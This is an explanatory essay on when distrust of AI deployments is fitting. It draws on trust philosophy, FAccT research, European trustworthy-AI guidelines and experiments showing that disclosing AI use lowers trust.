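# Distrust of AI: whether fairness, accountability and transparency measures promote it, and when it is appropriate

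## Trust, distrust and the three kinds of measure

Researchers, companies and governments ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be fair, accountable and transparent, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. FAccT, an academic conference devoted to these three qualities, has met since 2018. Advocates often defend this work as a way to build trust in AI, and so treat distrust as an obstacle to remove.

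The work also reveals faults, though, which complicates the defence. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications and wants to win its customers' confidence. It might adopt a fairness measure, meaning a test or correction aimed at unequal treatment of groups, such as a yearly comparison of how often the software turns down creditworthy men and creditworthy women. It might adopt a transparency measure, which discloses something about the system, such as rejection letters that say software produced the score and name the factors that weighed most. It might also adopt an accountability measure, which makes someone answer for the system, such as letting rejected applicants complain to an ombudsman who can overturn the decision. Then the yearly test shows that the software turned down creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. If the bank publishes the result, customers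 may think better of it for its candour, but a woman who reads it also has a good reason to keep her application away from this software. An honest report of a failure can have the same effects. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate explanation of how a system works may likewise give people reasons to distrust it in some respects, and that this distrust may be appropriate.

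### Reliance, trust and distrust

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work or someone will perform, and it does not require trust. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by what happens when things go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock. If it breaks, the people who rely on it may feel disappointed, but it has not betrayed them. Trust means accepting vulnerability to another in the expectation that they are able to do what one counts on them for and committed to doing it. It is usually limited to particular matters. A customer may trust a bank to keep her savings safe but not to give her disinterested advice.

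Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make someone or something deserve trust. Trust is the customer's attitude toward the bank or the software, and it may not match how trustworthy they are. Researchers use the word calibration for how closely people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness for the task at hand. Poor calibration can lead people to rely on a bad system or ignore a good one.

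Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Someone who has never heard of the bank's software neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrusting someone means taking an active negative stance towards them, expecting them to fail or disregard us when they owe us better. Philosophers dispute the details, but this expectation about what is owed separates distrust from merely deciding not to rely on someone. A contributor to *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) gives the example of a person whom nobody can rely on to be gregarious. Recognising this doesn't insult the person's character, whereas calling someone untrustworthy does.

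Some experimental evidence supports treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and had them rate the systems on the most widely used questionnaire in this area. It has seven positively worded items and five negatively worded ones, and its designers had treated all twelve as a single scale from distrust to trust. The new data fitted acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two factors. A later questionnaire for generative AI, in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), also separates the two, with "perceived risk" on the distrust side. Neither result is conclusive. Negatively worded items tend to cluster in questionnaires partly because of their wording, and a person can perceive risk in a system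 without distrusting anyone. Still, if people can hold both attitudes at once, a study that measures only trust may miss a disclosure's effect on distrust. By one estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

It also matters whose trust or distrust is in question. A user knowingly works with an AI system and can usually choose how far to rely on it. A subject is someone the system helps make decisions about, often without their knowledge or consent. In the bank, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most research on trust in AI focused on users, although members of the general public are mostly "not users of AI; they are subject to AI". A loan officer who distrusts the software can set its score aside, and if enough officers do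 so the vendor will hear about it. The applicant often cannot tell that software was involved, and could not inspect it if she knew. She has no comparable way to act on her distrust, so it will not put market pressure on the industry to improve.

Paaßen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. Luhmann tied trust to risk alone. On his terms, the officer takes a risk by using the score, but the applicant only faces a danger, so it is meaningless to expect her to trust the AI. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which applicants plainly do trust or distrust banks, but it shows how odd it is to ask for trust from people who had no say in the decision to use the system.

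### How policy linked the measures to trust

The best-known policy statement is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set out seven requirements. Three of them are transparency, accountability, and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The other four concern human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, and the well-being of society and the environment.

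Under fairness, the group wanted developers to avoid unfair bias and to involve the people their systems affect. Under accountability, it asked for systems that auditors can examine and for accessible redress when things go wrong. Under transparency, it wanted people to learn about a system's limitations as well as its capabilities. This requirement matters most here because telling people about a limitation tells them where not to trust the system, so the puzzle was already present in the guidelines. After a pilot phase in the second half of 2019, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, which it presented in July 2020.

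Strictly, these guidelines concern trustworthiness, a quality of systems. It is a further assumption that people will trust a trustworthy system. Other documents made this assumption openly. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) cites the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, whose drafters hoped that its principles would lay a foundation for social trust in intelligent systems. It also cites a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, 28 of which included trust as a principle. Only 12 of the 84 treated transparency as key to fostering trust, although many people now take that idea for granted.

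Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in a 2024 conference abstract, *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, that people who list fairness, accountability and transparency as features of trustworthy AI have not explained why these make a system worthy of trust. They propose that a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts of the decision, and accompanied by public evidence of both. If they are right, bias tests, disclosures and audits matter largely as evidence, so a bias test is useful only if it can also give people reason to distrust the system.

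### What the 2022 survey found

Knowles and colleagues wanted to know what researchers meant when they linked trust to fairness, accountability and transparency, since few of them explained it. They reviewed two sets of texts. The first came from a working group of 30 specialists assembled by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Members nominated texts and dropped any that at least two of them independently rejected, which left 78, most of them academic. The group then filled gaps with more texts, including social-science writing on trust. The second set was the 57 papers in the FAccT proceedings for 2018 to 2021, 24.3% of the total, that used "trust", "distrust" or a related word about AI.

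They sorted the texts by five questions, and each question drew three main kinds of answer.

| Question | Main answers in the literature |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Users; subjects; "controllers", who build, buy, monitor or regulate the system |
| In what? | The technology; the organisation that makes or deploys it; the surrounding structures, such as laws and sanctions |
| On what basis? | Understanding of the system; social dealings with the people responsible for it; feeling |
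| With what aim? | To maintain trust; to gain it; to restore it |
| Why does trust matter? | It leads to better decisions; it helps adoption; it has value in itself |

Five questions with three possible answers each allow 3⁵, or 243, combinations, so two papers on "trust in AI" may have almost no subject in common. The researchers saw three main groupings. Work on transparency mostly aims to help users make good decisions with a tool. Fairness tends to come up where an organisation wants people to accept the AI that affects them, and accountability where a system of rules is meant to address harm. The papers fit these groupings only loosely. Of the 23 fairness papers from FAccT, 10 discussed trust in the technology, which the researchers find odd because the people an AI affects can seldom judge the technology for themselves. They were also surprised that the accountability papers discussed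 regulators so little.

The second question in the table matters most for the puzzle about the bank. Trust in the technology concerns how well the software performs, how it works and what it is for. Trust in the organisation concerns the bank, and an applicant may think the software accurate while suspecting that the bank will use it against her. Trust in the surrounding rules concerns what Knowles and Richards treat as the relevant institution, the wider system that sets and enforces rules for such organisations. In their view, if companies field untrustworthy AI, that system has failed too. One disclosure can therefore raise one kind of trust and lower another. When the bank publishes its bad result, trust in the software ought to fall. Trust in the bank might rise, at least if it published voluntarily and then fixed the fault. If a regulator had to force the bank to publish, trust in the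 bank would fall and trust in the rules would rise. Losing one kind of trust can also lead to losing another. According to a finding in the texts that Knowles and colleagues reviewed, people who lose trust in an algorithm go on to lose trust in the organisation behind it.

Knowles and colleagues report that the FAccT papers stand out for exploring how fairness, accountability and transparency "can or should promote distrust". However, the examples they give there mostly describe unearned trust. Data scientists trust a system because its charts are easy to use, for instance, or efforts to make a dataset more representative lend the resulting AI an authority it may not merit. These examples are good reasons to want more distrust, but they don't show a measure producing it. Even in this set of papers, gaining trust was by far the most common aim.

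The researchers write that authors in the general literature on trust in AI commonly treat distrust as largely unwarranted, and as possibly the result of a failure to communicate how trustworthy the technology is. They say authors in the FAccT literature instead present distrust as the most appropriate stance towards AI for now, because nobody has satisfactorily resolved the potential harms and inequities.

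The survey does not prove either position. It describes what researchers had written by 2021, and the three who conducted the survey do not say how many of the 57 papers hold the view they attribute to the FAccT literature. They often had to infer a paper's idea of trust because it was not stated. Two of them, Knowles and Richards, had themselves argued the year before that the public has good reason not to trust AI until regulation provides real accountability, and their paper is among the 57.

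More recent work suggests that the confusion over terms has persisted. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at FAccT and a related conference on AI, ethics and society, and found that the field still conflates measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, the properties that warrant it. Transparency was the most commonly mentioned quality, appearing in 21 papers. Twenty papers considered users' trust and 12 considered citizens' trust. Thirty-four papers offered no explicit method for verifying or validating what they measured.

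### Whether the measures lower trust, and whether they should

Paaßen and colleagues think that checklists for trustworthy AI leave out the questions of whether people will trust a system that meets the requirements and whether they should. The puzzle about bias tests and failure reports involves the same two kinds of question. Whether publishing such a result lowers trust is a causal question, which a researcher could answer by showing the bank's result to some applicants, withholding it from others, and measuring trust and distrust in both groups. Whether trust ought to fall is a normative question, which no experiment on applicants' attitudes can settle. The answer depends on how the software actually treats people, how much a wrong decision harms them, and what the bank owes them.

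The answers need not agree. A clumsily worded disclosure can scare people away from a sound system. People can also trust a system when they shouldn't. Knowles and colleagues cite evidence that users can partly tell a system's right predictions from its wrong ones, but that plausible but spurious explanations can fool them. An honest failure report that makes people wary of a defective system improves calibration, even if the company that paid for the report in the hope of more trust considers it a failure.

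A clean result also does not settle whether people should trust a system. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that scores each customer's risk of future illness and uses the score to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets all kinds of requirements. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer would probably distrust it anyway, and that one could defend her distrust because the insurer makes money by overestimating risk. They add that this incentive would remain a reason for distrust even if the insurer did not overcharge anyone.

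## What distrust is and what makes it fitting

The insurer's customer distrusts a company that may never have overcharged anyone. Her distrust is fitting if the insurer is untrustworthy in this matter, so whether it is fitting depends on what untrustworthiness is. Philosophers disagree about that, partly because most of them developed theories of trust and treated distrust as an afterthought.

### From good will to commitments

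Much of the modern debate goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. In one of its examples, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. If they count on the shopkeeper to guard against poisoners because he wants to protect his profits, they are only relying on him. They trust him if they also believe that he wants them to come to no harm. People who trust someone also give that person some discretion over how to look after what they care about, and therefore the chance to harm it.

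Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, wrote that trust need not begin with a voluntary act and that the truster need not have thought of betrayal. She thus rejected reading "accepted" as implying a choice, which people seldom have when a bank or a public agency decides to use AI on them.

In 2014 Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, proposed to explain both trust and distrust by commitments. She thought it too narrow to treat distrust as expecting ill will, even if trust means expecting good will. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she pointed out that we can distrust a man because he is careless, without thinking that he means any harm. D'Cruz's handbook chapter, *Trust and Distrust*, quotes her definition. In short, we distrust someone to do something when we believe he has a commitment to do it but don't rely on him to keep it. Hawley doesn't rely on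 her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, and she would have nothing to apologise for if they surprised her with a bottle. It would be offensive to say that she distrusts them to buy it, because they never undertook to do so.

Hawley used "commitment" broadly. A commitment can be implicit or unwelcome, it can come with a role, and it can be made to someone other than the person who trusts. If your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on that promise, you trust the friend even though the friend promised you nothing. By the same reasoning, a loan applicant can distrust a software vendor that assured the bank, but not her, that its product treats men and women alike.

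Hawley's definition is too broad. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, imagines a shopper, Hilary, who is sure that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local store because she wants to support it. Hilary believes that the retailer has a commitment and doesn't rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly wrong. Tallant therefore adds that the non-reliance must come from doubts about whether the other party would keep the commitment. D'Cruz offers a harder case, in which a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doubts that they will, yet "distrust" seems the wrong word because he stands to profit if they fail. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may essentially be a defensive stance towards someone who seems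 to be a threat.

The Stanford entry describes another difficulty, raised by Andrew Kirton. A navy ship sank, and the enlisted men struggling in the water trusted their rescuers to ignore a duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first anyway, and one enlisted man who nearly drowned felt betrayed. If his reaction makes sense, people can owe us something other than what they are officially committed to doing. An organisation that fully follows its own AI policy may therefore still fail the people it affects.

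### Absence of trust, doubts about competence, and suspicion

D'Cruz's definition, which the Stanford entry quotes from an earlier article, is wider than Hawley's. He treats distrust as a tendency to withdraw from relying on people, or from being vulnerable to them, when one expects something of them as a matter of right. One withdraws because one sees them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity.

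Someone with no evidence either way neither trusts nor distrusts, and D'Cruz adds that people can return to this neutral position after losing trust. If you trust a woman because of her record of steadfastness and then learn that she never had another feasible option, her record no longer supports your trust, but you have learned nothing against her. Similarly, a hospital loses a reason for trust when it discovers that a vendor tested its diagnostic software on too few patients. The hospital has a reason for distrust only if the vendor knew, or should have known, that the test was inadequate.

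Doubts about competence are harder to classify. D'Cruz imagines that your nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, asks to represent you in a difficult case. You refuse because he is inexperienced, though you don't doubt his dedication. This need not be distrust, but it becomes distrust if you suspect that he is using you to launch his practice or think he is neglecting a professional duty to know his own limits. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) regards such honest failings as a common form of untrustworthiness. She describes the nice person who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and the overconfident person who promises more than he can do. She also warns of the opposite vice, being so cautious that you avoid making commitments at all. An AI vendor that sincerely overrates its product resembles the overconfident person, and its good intentions don't make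 it trustworthy.

Suspicion can exist without distrust. Baier discusses an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife and begins to suspect that she has aims for them that conflict with his. Baier argues that he can reasonably go on trusting her as long as he is confident that the motives he counts on will outweigh the conflicting ones. He will watch more closely but still leave her some discretion. Distrust also doesn't require a definite suspicion about any one act. A patient may distrust a doctor who seems too fond of drug companies' gifts without expecting any particular prescription to be bad.

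The reason for distrust also affects how far it spreads. If an electrician seems bad at wiring, you might still let him do the plumbing. If he took on the wiring without knowing his limits, you can't rely on him to tell you what else he is bad at. And if he took it on because he doesn't much care whether your house burns down, you have reason to distrust him in nearly everything. D'Cruz concludes that distrust based on perceived indifference or hostility is by nature more general than distrust based on perceived incompetence, though you might still rely on an indifferent or hostile person for certain tasks. So an error in a fraud-detection program is mostly a reason to distrust that program, but if the agency using it knew of the error and did nothing, you have some reason to distrust every other system the agency runs.

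### Distrust of the powerful

In *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), Meena Krishnamurthy draws her account of distrust from Martin Luther King Jr.'s writings about the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. She defines distrust as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act justly. King distrusted white moderates in this sense, although he thought they had good will and agreed with his goal. He blamed their inaction mostly on a lack of understanding, and partly on fear of social ostracism and reprisals.

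King's view of Bull Connor, the city's police commissioner, shows that a lack of trust can persist despite good behaviour. King granted that Connor's police had at times held back, but he thought this was because Connor saw restraint as the best way to defeat the protests. Krishnamurthy infers that, for King, trust required confidence that someone would act justly for the right reasons, while distrust required only confidence that they would not act justly, whatever the explanation. She also distinguishes horizontal distrust, between citizens, from vertical distrust, which citizens have towards institutions and their officials. A claimant who distrusts the agency that scores her for fraud risk has vertical distrust.

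Krishnamurthy argues that such distrust is valuable to democracy because it moves people to check abuses of power. In Birmingham, for example, merchants had promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, but a few signs came down only briefly and the rest stayed up. King and his supporters stopped expecting such promises to work and turned to sit-ins, boycotts and marches. Negotiations followed in May 1963, President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June, and President Johnson signed it the following year. Krishnamurthy compares this distrust with the checks and balances that James Madison wanted in the American constitution, which had failed to protect Black citizens.

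We cannot tell from one successful campaign how often distrust has such effects, and King's supporters had organisation, training and the power to boycott as well. D'Cruz also objects that people often distrust a politician or a doctor without predicting any specific failure. Krishnamurthy can accept this, because she offers her definition as politically useful and says there may be others. Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, thinks she claims too little. According to D'Cruz's summary, he holds that refusing to rely on representatives who will probably break their commitments is itself part of participating in a democracy, whether or not it prevents tyranny in a given case.

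Baier had already written that women, proletarians and former slaves "cannot ignore the virtues of watchful distrust". She added that people in an unjust system usually have to leave what they value within reach of the powerful, and so they behave as if they trusted them. Trust therefore can't safely be inferred from behaviour. If every lender in a city uses scoring software, the number of people who apply for loans is weak evidence of how many trust the software.

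Baier also proposed a test of whether a trusting relationship is morally sound. The relationship passes if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. Trust that depends on the other side's ignorance or fear usually fails the test. If a bank keeps its customers' confidence only because they don't know that its software favours men, publishing this will destroy their confidence, but by Baier's test the relationship was already corrupt. She allowed exceptions. For example, the public can properly trust intelligence officers while knowing little of what they do.

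### Trust in one respect, distrust in another

The management scholars Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that a person can trust and distrust someone at the same time. They treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions, whereas most researchers had placed them at opposite ends of one scale. Two dimensions give four combinations. People have little trust or distrust towards a casual acquaintance. They may have high trust and low distrust towards a colleague after years of good dealings, and low trust and high distrust towards someone who has given them several reasons to expect bad treatment. The novel combination is high trust with high distrust, which Lewicki and his colleagues thought might be the most common in complex working relationships.

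In their last combination, as Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill explain it in *Trust and distrust*, a person expects good treatment in some facets of the relationship and bad treatment in others. Critics led by David Schoorman replied in 2007 that this is to be expected if trust is specific to a domain. A manager may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but not to present it to senior executives. The critics saw no need for a separate dimension of distrust to explain this, and thought nobody could sustain both high trust and high distrust towards a person in general. Philosophers mostly agree that one cannot trust and distrust someone about the same matter at the same time.

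Saunders and colleagues tested the idea with 56 employees of two British local councils that were being reorganised. The employees sorted cards naming possible feelings about the changes, such as "trusting" and "distrustful", by how far they felt each one, then discussed their choices in interviews. The card sort gave little support to the claim that trust and distrust coexist, but it left open that they are separate attitudes, and in the interviews employees connected them with different expectations and behaviour. Shen surveyed 583 employees and also found the two distinct, but illustrates their coexistence with an employee who trusts management in some aspects and distrusts it in others. Nearly two decades after the original proposal, Lewicki himself co-wrote a review judging that the evidence on distrust in organisations "lacks coherence" (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017).

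These findings are compatible if we distinguish what the trust and the distrust are about. A customer can trust a bank to keep her savings safe and distrust it to judge her loan application fairly. It is much harder to see how she could expect the bank both to treat that application fairly and to cheat her on it. If she wavers or has mixed feelings, she hasn't settled on either attitude. A questionnaire about "the system" or "the company" as a whole can therefore produce high scores for both trust and distrust without showing that anyone holds both about the same matter.

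### Whether anyone can distrust a machine

The targets of distrust discussed so far have all been people or organisations. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines, thinks there are no other targets. In a commentary from the week the guidelines were published, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

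In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the argument behind this objection. To be trustworthy, something must have the right motives, good will or a sense of moral obligation. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues point out that, by the same argument, AI systems cannot be untrustworthy either. Calling a credit-scoring program untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like ascribing a colour to a number. They leave open whether future systems might have intentions and make their own moral judgments. The argument would not apply to such systems.

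An account of distrust based on commitments rather than good will still doesn't allow for distrust of machines. Hawley accepted that people speak of trusting a shelf to hold their books, but she took this to be mere reliance, since nobody thinks that the shelf has made a commitment or blames it when it falls. Freiman (2022) warns in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that people who keep calling AI trustworthy may end up assigning responsibility to things that nobody can hold responsible. Calling AI untrustworthy carries the same risk, because a bank would rather people blamed its algorithm than its managers.

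A common reply is that people who distrust an AI system actually distrust those behind it. Hasselbalch, who also sat on the Commission's expert group, and Søe want the debate to move from the public's trust to the trustworthiness of developers, companies and their business models. A bank that uses a program to judge applications is still committed to judging them fairly, even though the program itself has no commitments. Some philosophers doubt that even organisations can be trustworthy, as opposed to reliable. This doubt is easier to answer on a commitment view than on Baier's, because a public body plainly has duties, whereas its good will is hard to identify. Festenstein (2019) applies the commitment view to politics in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, arguing that citizens who trust officials are mainly judging what commitments the officials have and whether they are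 meeting them, and only secondarily whose interests motivate them.

Others reply that a less demanding notion of trust is enough for machines. Andrea Ferrario and co-authors, as described by Zanotti and colleagues, propose that a physician trusts a medical AI system when she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about what it can do. She might check its performance at first and stop once she has seen enough. Distrusting the system would presumably mean continuing to check, or refusing to use it. Zanotti and colleagues object that such accounts hardly distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one. They want to keep a separate notion of trust in AI, related to trust between people, that also covers the ethical choices people make in designing and using a system.

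The thinner notion of distrust is good enough for a physician deciding how closely to check a diagnosis, and for research on calibration. It cannot explain why an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects might resent her treatment or demand an apology, because those responses make sense only if someone owed her better. When she says that she distrusts the software, the most charitable reading is that she distrusts the people who built, bought or run it to treat her properly through it. If she means only that its scores are often wrong, "unreliable" fully expresses her meaning.

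### Fitting, justified and useful distrust

Distrust can be appropriate in three senses. It is fitting if its target is untrustworthy in the relevant respect. It is justified if the person's evidence supports it, even if the target turns out to be trustworthy. It is useful if it has good results, as Krishnamurthy thinks King's did. The Stanford entry similarly distinguishes "well-grounded" trust, which corresponds to "fitting" here, from justified trust, but it allows that the value of trusting can sometimes justify trust. For distrust, it is safer to keep value separate from evidence, because an accusation can have good results even if it is baseless and do harm even if it is true.

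Suppose a benefits agency uses software to find overpayments, and 999 of every 1,000 cases that the software flags are real overpayments. The agency stops payments at once in every flagged case, doesn't read appeals, and has never tried to find the claimants who were flagged by mistake. The software is accurate, but distrust of the agency is fitting because the agency owes claimants a hearing and doesn't care whether they get one. Whether a claimant's distrust is also justified depends on what she knows. If she knows that several neighbours have appealed and heard nothing, she has good evidence for it. If she knows only that her own payments have always been correct, her distrust is unjustified and is fitting only by luck.

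Whether distrust is useful is a separate question from whether it is fitting or justified. Claimants who distrust the agency may keep careful records, or band together and force it to read appeals. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, note that warranted distrust can protect other people as well as the person who has it. But some claimants might respond by giving up benefits to which they are entitled, and their distrust would then leave them poorer even though it was fitting and justified.

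Now suppose a second agency's software wrongly flags 100 claimants in every 1,000 cases because the supplier corrupted some records while transferring them. This agency tested the software before using it. Its staff check every flag before stopping any payment, and when they discover the error rate, they publish it and write to everyone affected. Nobody should rely on the flags, but distrust of the agency's regard for claimants is not fitting, because the agency is doing what it owes them. Distrust of the supplier may well be fitting. A claimant who has heard nothing from the agency except a letter wrongly accusing her of an overpayment may still be justified in distrusting it. The published error rate and an apology should change her mind. Her distrust, though mistaken, might still have been useful if it led her to query the letter before the agency found the fault.

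The verdict on the second agency is less certain with regard to competence. A single failure doesn't make anyone incompetent, just as a friend who misses an appointment because of an accident hasn't betrayed you. But if the agency had no staff who could judge whether such software was sound, it took on a task it could not perform responsibly, like Hawley's overconfident man. Claimants could then fittingly distrust its competence to run automated checks while still trusting its intentions.

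### Conditions for fitting distrust of an AI deployment

The cases suggest that someone's distrust of an AI deployment is fitting when two conditions hold:

1. The people or organisation she distrusts owe something to those whom the deployment affects, because of a promise, a role, a law or ordinary decency.
2. They are liable to fail in that obligation, either because they lack the competence to meet it or because they have too little regard for the people to whom they owe it.

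Neither condition requires that anyone has already been harmed. The first agency is untrustworthy even towards the 999 claimants whose cases it decides correctly, because it would have treated them no better if the software had been wrong. Harm is also not enough to make distrust fitting, as the second agency shows. Under these conditions, distrust is fitting only in the matter where the failure is likely, although a lack of regard will usually affect many matters.

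The insurer is a harder case. It profits from overestimating risk, which is evidence that helps justify the customer's distrust, but it can have a motive to cheat without being liable to cheat. Suppose it charges everyone correctly, but only because a regulator inspects its scores. Hawley held that behaving in line with one's commitments is enough for trustworthiness, whatever the motive, so for her the insurer is trustworthy about premiums. For Baier, customers who know why the insurer charges correctly are relying on its fear of the regulator rather than trusting it. A more practical question is what the insurer would do where the regulator does not look. If it would overcharge there, distrust is fitting in those matters even while the inspected premiums are correct.

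A bank may test its software and find that it turned down creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. If the bank keeps using the software unchanged, it shows too little regard for women, whom it owes equal treatment, and their distrust is fitting however candidly it published the result. Even after the bank withdraws the software and reviews the rejected applications, women have reason to distrust its competence if it should have run the test before rejecting anyone.

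## How transparency can lower trust, or raise it wrongly

A bank can tell applicants that it uses AI, how its scoring program works, why the program rejected them, or where the program fails and whose interests it serves. Only some of this information bears on whether the bank or its program deserves trust. If people learn that the bank is less competent or less committed than they had supposed, a fall in trust corrects a mistake. If they would have reacted just as badly to a careful bank with a sound program, the fall is a side effect of the disclosure. Disclosure can also raise trust wrongly, if it would have reassured people just as much about a careless bank with a flawed program.

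### Disclosing that AI was used

The most extensive evidence comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), in which Schilke and Reimann, two management researchers at the University of Arizona, report 13 experiments. Participants judged people and organisations, including supervisors, subordinates, professors and investment funds, that either did or did not disclose using AI for tasks ranging from communication and analysis to art. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those that disclosed it. The researchers give the total as more than 5,000 participants in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives it as more than 3,000, but the researchers' own figure is probably more reliable.

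*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Glessmer (2025), in her notes on the research, adds that students also trusted the professor who used AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant, so they weren't simply objecting to the professor delegating the grading.

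Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty as a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. In many jobs people still expect a human to do the thinking and writing, so admitting AI use looks like a breach of the role. Three of the experiments tested and supported this explanation. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove it. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Familiarity with AI did not eliminate it, although *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, found a milder reaction among readers who knew more about AI.

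Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. Disclosing it therefore preserves more trust than being exposed, but keeping quiet and never being found out preserves the most. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public-health messages. When the institution disclosed at the outset that AI had produced the message, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of it, but the institution kept its credibility. When the disclosure came only afterwards, readers thought the institution less trustworthy and less transparent. This loss of trust in the institution is easier to defend as a correction, because readers had learned something about its candour. But its earlier silence was a failing only if it owed them the information.

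All these results about professors, designers and institutions concern trust in whoever used the AI, so they don't show that students distrust grading software. In a passage Glessmer quotes, Schilke and Reimann say people trust someone who discloses AI use even less than they trust an AI doing the same task alone.

In their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the two researchers make this focus explicit and try to break legitimacy into parts. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The disclosure also lowered ratings of how typical the director's working practices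 were, how committed he was to his job and how authentic he seemed. The researchers think that people first notice something unusual and then doubt the person's commitment and sincerity, but they cannot establish this order because they measured these perceptions without manipulating them separately.

Written interviews in the same project support this account less than they appear to. The researchers asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance, a personnel manager, used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. They then asked the 76 who had concerns how her conduct might violate "moral legitimacy", defined as doing the right thing and being sincere. Many answers raised worries about sincerity, but the researchers had already suggested that concern in their definition.

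The director may deserve some of the loss of trust. An employee can reasonably expect a director to give a dismissal some thought, and handing the letter to ChatGPT is some evidence that he gave it little. But the letter was the same in both groups, and participants could not tell whether he had written a careful outline first or rewritten the draft afterwards. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. If it does, the director could regain trust without changing his behavior, which suggests that the penalty depends more on custom than on how well he treats his staff. A low score also need not mean distrust. One item asked whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a critical task without being able to monitor him, and people can say no about any stranger without distrusting them.

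*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gives a clearer example of an undeserved fall in trust. Participants at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of ethical dilemmas. This rose to 47% once they could see that the advice was of high quality, and to 53.7% when the researchers concealed its source. The first rise brought people's opinions closer to the quality of the advice. The label caused the remaining gap, because the advice had not changed.

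Labels don't always lower trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise research abstracts written by humans, written by a language model, or edited by a model. Readers who knew how much AI had contributed gave higher ratings for trust and quality than readers who had to guess. This comparison differs from Schilke and Reimann's because readers asked to guess are already looking for signs of AI. Disclosure may have settled these readers' suspicions, whereas the warehouse workers probably had none until they saw the notice.

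News readers' reactions also vary more than the 13 experiments suggest. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies. Only ten covered disclosure, and most of those found no effect or one that depended on circumstances. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when a label implied full automation without human oversight, which is sensible if human editors catch errors. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found in an experiment with 1,171 people that AI-generated images lowered trust in a news organisation however it disclosed them. Readers still responded more favourably when the organisation said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money. Motives are relevant to trustworthiness, but these readers knew only what the organisation said its motives were.

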